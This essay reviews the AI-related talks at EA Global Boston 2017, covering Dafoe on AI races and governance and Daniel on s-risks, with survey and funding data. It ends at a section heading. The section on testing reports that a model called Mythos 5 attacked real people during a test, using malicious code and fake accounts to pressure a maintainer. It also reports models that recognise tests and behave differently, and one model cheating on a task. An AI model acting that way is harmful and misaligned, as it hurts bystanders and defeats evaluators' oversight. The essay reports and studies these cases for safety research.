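# EA Global: Boston 2017: the recorded talks on AI risk, s-risks and AI policy

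## The conference, its 27 recordings and what effective altruists thought about AI in 2017

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and engineered pandemics, and many choose a charity or career based on the comparison. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs a conference series for them called EA Global. EA Global: Boston took place on 2–4 June 2017 at the Harvard University Science Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. CEA later posted the talks on YouTube, and a few of them are about advanced AI and its possible risks.

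### A conference for speculative causes

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran a single main conference in 2016 and found that surprisingly few people travelled to it. For 2017 it planned three and expected at least 400 to 500 people at each, according to its *Update on EA Global 2017* (2016). Boston had the most experimental brief, which was to cover "new, upcoming, and speculative causes and interventions", with a particular interest in "Cause X", the movement's name for an important problem it has so far overlooked.

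When Labenz (2017) announced the dates in *Save the Date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco*, the theme was "Frontiers of Effective Altruism" and the programme had strands on society, technology and science, but none specifically on risk from advanced AI. The society strand covered law, government, policy and coordination. For technology, the organisers suggested machine learning, technological unemployment, digital currencies and "moonshots". Science topics ranged from CRISPR gene editing to psychology's replication crisis.

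The San Francisco event of 11–13 August was the largest of the year and focused on the EA community itself. It had many workshops and left much of the programme to the attendees. CEA planned the London event of 3–5 November around the movement's philosophical and technical principles. Over 500 people attended the London event, according to the EA Newsletter of 7 November 2017.

All 27 Boston videos were online within about a month of the conference, according to the EA Newsletter of 7 July 2017. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists 26 of them. The other, an update from the charity evaluator GiveWell, is in the EA Global podcast feed. Most of the talks are not about AI. George Church spoke on gene editing, for example, Lewis Bollard on farm animals and Neha Narula on blockchains. Four are about advanced AI or the wider class of risks in which effective altruists place it.

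| Talk | Speaker | Post in 2017 | Transcript and its reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI revolution and international politics | Allan Dafoe | Political scientist at Yale, affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford | Yes, 18 minutes |
| Why s-risks are the worst existential risks | Max Daniel | Executive director of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group on s-risks | Yes, 22 minutes |
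| Effective altruism in government | Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services | Yes, 9 minutes |
| Effective altruism, existential risk, and existential hope | Max Tegmark | Physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute | None |

No transcript of Tegmark's talk has turned up. Two other titles relate to AI less directly: Vikash Mansinghka's, on AI-assisted data analysis for humanitarian causes, and Alison Fahey's, on whether a universal basic income could support people "in the face of technology".

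The opening talk, by the philosopher William MacAskill, also lacks a transcript. According to CEA's description, MacAskill celebrated the movement's successes of 2016 and 2017, made recommendations for its future and announced EA Grants, a new funding scheme. Claire Zabel spoke for the Open Philanthropy Project, the largest funder associated with the movement, now called Coefficient Giving. That talk is billed in its title as a general update with highlights from the foundation's science funding. Neither description mentions AI.

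None of the 27 recordings has a title about the technical side of making AI safe. Someone who watched only these recordings would think of AI mainly as a problem for diplomats, officials and moral philosophers. The gap looks odd for a conference on frontiers, but the San Francisco conference covered the subject ten weeks later. Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Jan Leike of DeepMind sat on a panel about AI. Leike also joined a panel about working in the field, with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Katja Grace gave a talk called "AI safety", and Daniel Dewey explained Open Philanthropy's grants.

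### The terms the speakers took for granted

An existential risk, as Nick Bostrom defines it, is one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut its potential. The definition covers both human extinction and a disaster that civilisation survived but could never recover from. People in the movement often treated existential risk and extinction risk as the same thing. One commenter on *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) complained that even those who knew the term used it "to mean extinction only". The difference matters particularly for Daniel's talk on s-risks, because someone has to be alive to suffer. An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far.

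Superintelligent AI means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Open Philanthropy used the looser term "transformative AI", which covers any AI whose impact would match or exceed that of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. In the San Francisco talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. Because of this modest chance, and because its money would matter most if such AI came early, the foundation favoured work that would be useful within twenty years.

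AI safety is technical work to make AI systems do what their makers intend. AI strategy was the 2017 name for what most people now call AI governance, the study of how states, firms and institutions should handle advanced AI. Dewey made a similar division between misalignment risks and strategic risks. Misalignment risks arise when people hand much of their influence over the world to AI systems that do not reliably pursue the goals their operators meant. Strategic risks arise from how people act. Governments or companies may race each other, start a conflict before a rival gets ahead, or use a decisive lead for their own benefit. Strategic risks can make misalignment risks worse, because a developer in a race has to divide its resources between making a system safe and winning.

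Dewey thought that university machine learning departments already had people with the right skills for safety work, so a funder could pay for professors and students. Strategy had no equivalent department. It required combined knowledge of geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology, and Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure" how to build a field out of that.

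### Where AI stood among the causes

Effective altruists choose between causes partly by tractability, how easy it is to make progress on a problem, and neglectedness, how little effort the problem already receives. Advanced AI was highly neglected in 2017, and opinion in the movement was shifting towards it, but it was not yet the most popular cause.

Volunteers at Rethink Charity surveyed effective altruists in 2017 and asked them to rate each cause, from "the top priority" down to no resources. McCormick reported that 601 respondents, nearly 41%, rated global poverty the top priority. About 19% chose research into which causes matter most, and 237 people, about 16%, chose AI. A commenter objected that the survey grouped health, education and economic work under poverty but split concern for the long-run future into AI and everything else. The objection is fair, but poverty would still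 rank first if the long-run categories were combined, since 150 people put other far-future risks first, which makes the combined total at most 387.

The share of respondents who wanted no EA resources to go to AI had dropped from about 16% in the earlier surveys to about 6%. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 62.7% of respondents called AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. Much of the movement therefore took AI seriously without ranking it first. Respondents chose to take part and were not randomly sampled, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the views of other effective altruists.

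*Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) followed 184 people who answered the survey in both 2015 and 2017. For each cause, it subtracted the number of people who had stopped rating it "top" or "near top" from the number who had started to. AI had a net gain of 29 people and other far-future causes gained 14, while poverty lost 8 and politics lost 13. Because the same people answered twice, this is better evidence that people changed their minds than a comparison of two different groups would be. It still leaves out anyone who drifted away in between, perhaps because they disliked where the movement was going. The trend continued, and in the 2024 survey around 70% of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, level with global health and poverty, and slightly more people picked AI as the single top cause (*Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community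 members prioritize?*).

The money was small, though it was growing fast. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives estimated spending by groups that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from AI:

| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

Nearly all of the 2014 money went to two organisations, FHI and MIRI. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme on the subject. Part of the growth in spending comes from the way the estimate treats salaries. It includes an assumed $300,000 a year for each researcher in industry, so a scientist who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI could add about ten times as much to the total for the same work. Total spending doubled in 2016, while strategy budgets rose by about 20%. AI Impacts counted the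 Global Politics of AI team at Yale, Dafoe's university, among small groups that mostly paid little or nothing.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, at $10 million a year for three years. Each year's instalment nearly equalled the forecast for the whole field. Adding the two figures together would be a mistake, because most of OpenAI's work went into advancing AI and not into making it safe. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this and expected the main benefit to come from the partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks, and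 that a funder who wanted a say needed to be close to it.

The announcement included several reasons for doubt. OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might increase the risks, though by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

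The foundation's other AI grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records that FHI got $1,995,425 the same month, about a fifteenth of OpenAI's sum. MIRI had received $500,000 in 2016 despite the funder's "strong reservations about their research agenda". *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a renewal at $3.75 million over three years. Dewey also described large grants to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal.

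In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at EA Global London in 2018, Garfinkel said that only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants targeted AI risk. It is unclear whether this means 5% of the grants or 5% of the dollars, and the two could differ a lot because one grant was for $30 million. Garfinkel guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on technical safety or governance with a focus on the very long term. Yet career advisers recommended the field warmly, and effective altruists discussed it a great deal. This mismatch worried Garfinkel because there were few published arguments for putting AI first, and Garfinkel did not find them decisive.

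### Asilomar and the call for strategists

Some of the Boston speakers had met five months earlier at Asilomar in California, where the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers on 5–8 January 2017. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio all spoke, and Open Philanthropy was among the sponsors. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Tegmark as an organiser who gave the welcome, Matheny as a member of the policy and governance panel, and Dafoe as giving a short talk and sitting on a panel at the workshop beforehand. MacAskill is in the group photograph. Daniel's name is missing, which fits with s-risks then being the concern of a small research group outside the coalition that was forming around AI risk.

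The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the participants' 23 principles in three groups: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The organisers gathered proposals before the meeting and kept a principle only if 90% of the scientists agreed to it, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*. Under principle 5, teams that develop AI should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under principle 21, planning for catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. Under principle 23, superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

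The 90% threshold led to broad wording. The only arms race the principles mention by name is one in lethal autonomous weapons, and they include no means of enforcement. Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI, welcomed them as a step towards a shared understanding but saw a gap between such abstract principles and actions a person could take. He said in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017) that it was "not totally clear" what any individual could do to stop an arms race.

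That interview came out on 6 June, two days after the Boston conference closed. It accompanied Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers advice organisation, published on 7 June 2017. The guide separates short-term questions of AI policy, such as liability for driverless cars and bias in algorithms, from long-term ones that arise only with much more capable systems, or become far more acute with them. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the long-term questions. Effective altruists favour neglected problems, so this was a reason to work on them. The guide describes four kinds of role: research, jobs inside government and industry, advocacy, and recruiting others. Brundage advised people with research experience to consider research first, because there were still too few good proposals to advocate.

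In the interview Brundage compared AI policy with AI safety a few years before. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had given safety researchers a statement of their problem and some vocabulary, and concrete research programmes had followed. In policy, people had begun to agree on what they wanted to avoid, but had nothing "super actionable". As an example of what might come next, Brundage described an arrangement that would give developers access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they submitted to safety monitoring, but said that even this was not fully worked out.

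## Allan Dafoe on AI and international politics

Dafoe studied the causes of war before turning to AI, and the talk also moves from war to AI. Dafoe argued that the rarest wars do the most harm, that the same reasoning applies to human extinction, and that a race to build advanced AI could cause extinction. Dafoe's website lists the Boston talk under *Select Recorded Talks* as a "slightly more introductory" companion to one on AI governance at EA Global London later in 2017.

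### From the largest wars to future lives

Dafoe asked which wars a research group should study to reduce the harm from war. The most common are civil wars with relatively few deaths, which are also the ones in the news. But the two world wars killed more people than all the small wars together. Some of his colleagues thought that democracy, capitalism and nuclear weapons had made great-power war obsolete, but Dafoe replied that it was still possible, even if unlikely.

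No war has killed a billion people, so estimating the expected harm from such wars means extrapolating from smaller ones. Their pattern is close to a power law, in which every tenfold rise in deaths makes a war rarer by the same factor. If that factor is below ten, the biggest wars account for most of the expected deaths. For example, if wars ten times as deadly are three times as rare, each step up the scale adds more than three times as many expected deaths as the one below it. Dafoe said that unless the extrapolation is extremely conservative, most of the harm comes from wars that kill a billion people or more. This result is fragile, because nobody can check whether the pattern holds at that scale. But the world wars alone show that a researcher who ignores rare wars will miss most of the deaths.

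A war that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives. Dafoe's estimate of their number, which the talk presented as conservative, assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time and that this continues for a billion years. With lives of 100 years, the sum is:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

If 10¹⁶ (10,000 trillion) lives are at stake, an action that cuts the risk of extinction by one ten-trillionth (10⁻¹³) saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹³ = 1,000 lives in expectation. Dafoe warned that the numbers "aren't meant to be taken too seriously" and called them "thinking heuristics". One reason for caution is that the calculation assumes the action lowers the risk. A project that is just as likely to raise the risk by 10⁻¹³ as to lower it by that amount saves nobody in expectation.

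Nick Bostrom, whose idea of existential risk Dafoe used, had published an objection to this style of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). In the paper, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Something seems wrong with a rule that lets a stranger take his wallet this way.

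Hayden Wilkinson replied to objections of this kind in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Swapping a certainty of saving some lives for a very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more looks like an improvement, but enough such swaps end in a minuscule chance of an astronomical benefit. Anyone who rejects that result must either refuse one swap that barely differs from the others or deny that "better than" carries over from one swap to the next. This makes the objection harder to defend, though it hardly makes the mugger's offer attractive. Dafoe also had a simpler defence, because he later put the risk from AI at around 5%, far above one in ten trillion. One person's effect on that risk may still be tiny, so this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

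### AlphaGo and the survey of AI researchers

Older AI systems followed rules that programmers wrote, and they failed at things people do instantly, such as recognising a face. Dafoe explained that machine learning systems find their own solutions. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built one that received only the pixels and the score of Atari games and became superhuman at many of them. Its Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then played itself about ten million times.

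Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, expected to beat AlphaGo by a near-landslide in 2016. He lost the first three games and won only the fourth. Dafoe treated this as an allegory for humanity, which should want at least a few years' notice before machines overtake it at "strategically relevant tasks". The comparison is better than Dafoe made it sound, because Lee had judged AlphaGo by its games against a weaker professional five months earlier, and the program had improved a great deal since.

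Dafoe took his dates from a survey he had helped run, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded in May and June 2016. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 10% chance after nine years (about 2025) and 50% after 45 years (about 2061).

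The survey also asked about the long-run effects on humanity. The median answers were 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Dafoe remarked that an industry does not often give its own work a 5% chance of causing human extinction. This was imprecise, since 82% of the respondents worked in academia and extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome. But later rounds mostly support his reading. A survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

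| Survey year | Respondents | Year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a separate team that used a slightly looser definition. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to mean much. Four years after the 2019 survey, the larger sample's 50% date was thirteen years earlier than it had been the year before.

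Selection bias is probably only a minor reason to doubt these dates. The 2016 invitation did not mention the topic, and the people who replied closely resembled those who did not in seniority, citations and country. The wording of the questions is a much bigger reason. In 2016, some respondents were asked about automating every job, which sounds nearly the same as doing every task, and their 50% point was 122 years away. In 2023, people who estimated the chance of success by a fixed year put the 50% point 34 years away, while people who estimated the year for a fixed chance put it 17 years away.

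Newer forecasts disagree even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as a system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If that happens, the median year is 2050. The experts also expected AI to complete software tasks of 3 hours 24 minutes with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The evaluator METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open, so the panel may have underestimated the pace of progress.

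In November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had thought such a large speed-up very unlikely by that date. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence covers only the automation of AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that an automated researcher cannot collect quickly.

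The 2050 and 2027 dates differ partly because the panel answered six months before METR's report and partly because of definitions. Dafoe thought a 10–20% chance of human-level AI within ten or twenty years was enough to justify a lot of preparation, so the argument holds with either date. Dafoe's own forecast, that "big things" would happen between the early 2020s and 2080, was too wide to help much with planning.

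### Would enough time make alignment testable?

Dafoe wanted to push the 5% as close to zero as possible and saw two ways to do it, one of which was AI safety. Dafoe borrowed Stuart Russell's account of the problem, in which machines very effectively pursue a goal that somebody specified wrongly, rather than waking up and turning on people.

The other was AI strategy. Here the talk depended on a conjecture, which Dafoe found plausible, that alignment (giving a system the values its maker intends) is not very hard for a developer who has time to test the finished system before releasing it, as a company tests a drug. A developer without time can hardly test it at all. If the conjecture is right, the danger lies in a race, because a developer who stops to test may lose to one who does not.

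Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had worried publicly about a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Dafoe's slides from later in 2017 date the remark to January, the month of the Asilomar conference. Hassabis expected the problem to be even harder between national governments. Dafoe agreed and pointed to "AI nationalism", in which countries without a company like Google or Amazon try to build one.

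The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because an AI model may be able to recognise a test and act differently, whereas a pill works the same way in a trial as it does afterwards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

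*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated replays of the situation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it told the researchers that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. This behaviour makes it hard for testers to tell what the model would do outside a test, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence of failure anyway. The incident also undermines the idea of testing before release, because the attack on real people happened during the test.

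Good behaviour in a test is even harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model often said it was being tested. In its own audits, Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that recognising a test had influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The audits did not measure how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

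Other results are less alarming. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. This may explain a tentative finding by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", which revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence.

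Dafoe's conjecture is half right. A developer in a hurry will test badly, but one with plenty of time can also be misled if it keeps repeating tests that the model recognises. Time would help more if it were spent on better methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside tester can use such a method only if the developer gives it access to the model's internals, so cooperation between companies and testers matters as much as time.

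During questions, Dafoe also limited the conjecture to whether one person who knows what they want could build a machine that pursues it. Whether people could agree on what to build is a separate problem, and Dafoe asked for help with it.

### Who should control it, and whether anyone could stop it

An audience member asked what a governance board for AI might look like. Dafoe had no blueprint but described a trade-off between legitimacy and effectiveness. Many people see the UN General Assembly as legitimate because every country has a vote, but it is not especially effective, and an ideal plan is worthless if the people with power reject it. He said that whatever body develops such AI should at least have a constitution that commits it to the common good. It should also be transparent enough for citizens to see whether it follows that constitution, and accountable, meaning that people can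 replace its leaders peacefully. Dafoe called these basic principles of institutional design. The harder problem is getting rival states to accept them while each still hopes to win.

Another questioner asked why people should build AI at all if the chance of extinction is 5%. Dafoe answered that there is a real trade-off, because AI might cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that stopping AI progress is "politically infeasible", whatever the merits. Dafoe did not explain why, but made an argument that would support this second point in a much later interview with 80,000 Hours. Dafoe said there that technology only opens a door, and "military economic competition" forces people through. If one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

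This argument explains well why one country or company would find it hard to stop alone. It is a weaker objection to a joint agreement, which would aim to remove the advantage of going ahead. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, has also called for a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No such agreement exists, so Dafoe has been right so far, but people who know the field well no longer rule the idea out.

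### From a private partnership to government powers

When the host asked what all this activity had produced, Dafoe repeated a remark from Asilomar that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years before. Back then only a handful of people worked on safety full-time, and by 2017 the leading AI groups had safety teams. Dafoe said much of the thinking on strategy was not yet public but expected a lot of it to appear within a year. The work met resistance within Dafoe's own discipline, where a colleague at Yale had asked how anyone could be empirical about the future.

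The forecast was roughly right. The reading list for a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, includes a report by Miles Brundage and others on malicious uses of AI, and a paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on what policy for superintelligent AI should aim at. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) then set out a research agenda for the field, covering risks from unemployment and inequality to totalitarianism and unstable relations between powers. According to Dafoe's outline of the subject in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the announcement of a Stanford talk, researchers should first understand the technology, then the interests of the actors and how they might avoid an arms race, and only then ask which forms of global governance are possible.

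Dafoe became director of the Governance of AI Program at FHI. The programme grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation. Dafoe, who had warned about races between AI developers, moved to one of them, Google DeepMind, to work on the safety and governance of its most advanced models. The move gave Dafoe more influence over the company's decisions but less independence from it.

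In 2017 Dafoe named the Partnership on AI, an industry body that had just admitted non-profits such as FHI, as the place where AI governance happened. He expected governments to get more involved "at some point". The partnership was voluntary, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

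The United States has done this less formally. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A Lawfare analysis in October 2026 called the result a licensing system in practice. Companies still decide what to build and do much of the testing, so governments have taken over only part of the job. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme, so the public cannot make the check that Dafoe wanted transparency to allow.

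## Max Daniel on s-risks

In an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, a man called Matt sells copies of human minds as virtual assistants. Each copy runs on a small egg-shaped device and controls its owner's home. When one copy, Greta, refuses to work, Matt speeds up time inside the device so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

Daniel opened *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* with this story. He did not expect it to come true in this form, but he thought more plausible disasters could share two of its features. The victim is a computer program that can suffer, and the man hurts her to make her obey, not because he wants her pain for its own sake.

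Daniel led the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. His written version of the talk, *S-risks* (2017), contains some arguments that are not in the transcript, and FRI revised part of it in June 2019.

### From a car crash to cosmic suffering

Daniel built his definition of an s-risk on a diagram by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts risks by scope (how many people a disaster affects) and severity (how badly it affects each of them). A stolen car and a fatal crash are both personal in scope, but the theft is "endurable" in severity and the crash is "crushing". Existential risks are crushing for all or almost all future generations.

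Bostrom also added two labels to the diagram in brackets, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity. He explained in a note that some theories of value allow for states much worse than death, then set both ideas aside. Daniel used both labels, placing s-risks where cosmic scope and hellish severity intersect.

| Risk | Scope | Severity for each victim |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal car crash | Personal | Crushing |
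| One person tortured for life | Personal | Hellish |
| Human extinction | All future generations | Crushing |
| S-risk | Cosmic | Hellish |

Daniel thought an s-risk would be about as bad for each victim as factory farming. He considered the life of a hen in a battery cage worse than no life at all. An s-risk would have far more victims, perhaps throughout the universe.

Daniel used "cosmic" differently from Bostrom, whose note describes a disaster that leaves our part of the universe unable to produce intelligent beings. Bostrom's disaster could therefore leave the universe empty, whereas Daniel's requires a heavily populated one.

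Since Daniel defined s-risks as having the worst scope and the worst severity, the claim in his title is true by definition. It is less clear that all s-risks are existential risks, and the 2019 revision includes an exception. If a universe were one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could call it the full potential of Earth-originating life. Bostrom's definition of existential risk would then not apply, because nothing would have cut that potential short. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives a more lopsided example, in which an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. This counts as an s-risk even though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

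The written version now opens with a newer definition, under which suffering must be significant compared with all expected future suffering. The 2017 definition compared it with all the suffering on Earth so far. The change matters if the future is very large, because an event could then cause far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth and still account for only a tiny part of the expected total.

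### Why "worst" does not mean "first"

Daniel warned the audience against a tempting argument:

1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. So the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

The first premise fails because "worst" here refers only to scope and severity. If s-risks could not happen, or nobody could do anything about them, working on them would be a waste. A person choosing a cause also needs to know how probable, tractable and neglected the risk is.

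Some people believe on moral grounds that the worst outcomes deserve priority. Daniel accepted that this belief gives extra reasons to work on s-risks, but did not rely on it. Bostrom shows that a strict version, the rule of always choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, has odd results. Nobody can completely rule out extinction, so under this rule people should act as if it were about to happen, for example by partying.

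Whether to prioritize s-risks or extinction still depends heavily on a person's values. The Center on Long-Term Risk expresses these as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness the person thinks would make up for one unit of suffering. Preventing extinction is good by that person's values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than the exchange rate. Suppose two people both expect 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. One thinks 100 units are enough and should want humanity to survive. The other requires 10,000 and should expect survival to do more harm than good, unless somebody can improve the future first.

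Prominent effective altruists had privately estimated the ratio at a million to one. The center considers this far too optimistic, though it accepts that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering if the two count equally. Most of that expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it, so the center is less confident that the median future would be good on balance. It also advises people who focus on suffering to cooperate with those who work to prevent extinction. Daniel made a similar case for cooperation in Boston, where he compared people who care about the far future to travellers in one vehicle. Some mainly want to avoid a thunderstorm and others to reach the sunshine, but they all lose if they fight over the steering wheel.

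One questioner asked whether a being might prefer a miserable existence to none. Daniel replied that there are often practical reasons to respect such a preference, but that some suffering must be worse than non-existence, since most people would choose an hour of sleep over an hour of torture. This comparison does not answer the question, because a person could agree that an hour of torture is worse than an hour of nothing and still prefer a life that includes the torture to no life at all.

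### Three routes to an s-risk

Daniel thought the most plausible s-risks would need two technologies. One was artificial sentience, the capacity of a non-biological system to have experiences, including suffering. The other was superintelligent AI, which could spread sentient beings through space.

He said that few current views in the philosophy of mind rule out artificial sentience in principle, and that researchers had already published a roadmap for copying a human brain in software. During questions he described a thought experiment in which someone replaces your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. It is hard to say which replacement would make you stop mattering. If the intuition is sound, it supports sentience in something that works just like a brain, such as Greta, but gives much less support for sentience in an AI with a different design.

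The first route to an s-risk is evil intent, which Daniel thought very unlikely. The second is accident. The earliest sentient programs might resemble animals more than people and be unable to tell anyone they were suffering, so their makers could run huge numbers of them without noticing.

Accidents could also come from a paperclip maximiser, the standard toy example of a superintelligent AI whose goal is neither kind nor cruel. It tries to make as many paperclips as possible, and people die because it uses the Earth as raw material. Daniel added that it might run simulations containing sentient beings, to improve its production or to estimate its chance of meeting aliens. It might also create worker programs that learn from pain, as a person learns not to touch a hot plate.

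The third route to s-risks is conflict. Competitors may do terrible things to get ahead even if all of them dislike the result, as in most wars. FRI's 2016 paper had mentioned a particularly nasty version, in which one side threatens to create suffering to extort something from a more compassionate opponent. Such a threat works only on someone who cares about the suffering, so compassion alone does not protect against this kind of s-risk.

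The paperclip maximiser may be a poor example. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, the FRI report that Daniel recommended for more detail, points out that a maximiser has a reason to limit its simulations, because each one uses matter that could have become paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip has no such reason. It could fill galaxies with research and defences, and any suffering in them would not interfere with its goal. Gloor therefore thought that an AI with an easily satisfied goal might cause more suffering than one whose goal can never be fully satisfied.

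Gloor also described "near misses", which Daniel left out, where an AI's makers try to give it good values and almost succeed. For example, an AI might try to fill the universe with human-like beings in conditions its makers believed were good, but a mistake makes those conditions miserable. An AI with no interest in minds would have no reason to create such beings, so a partial success in AI safety could lead to more suffering than a complete failure.

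### Are s-risks nearly as likely as extinction?

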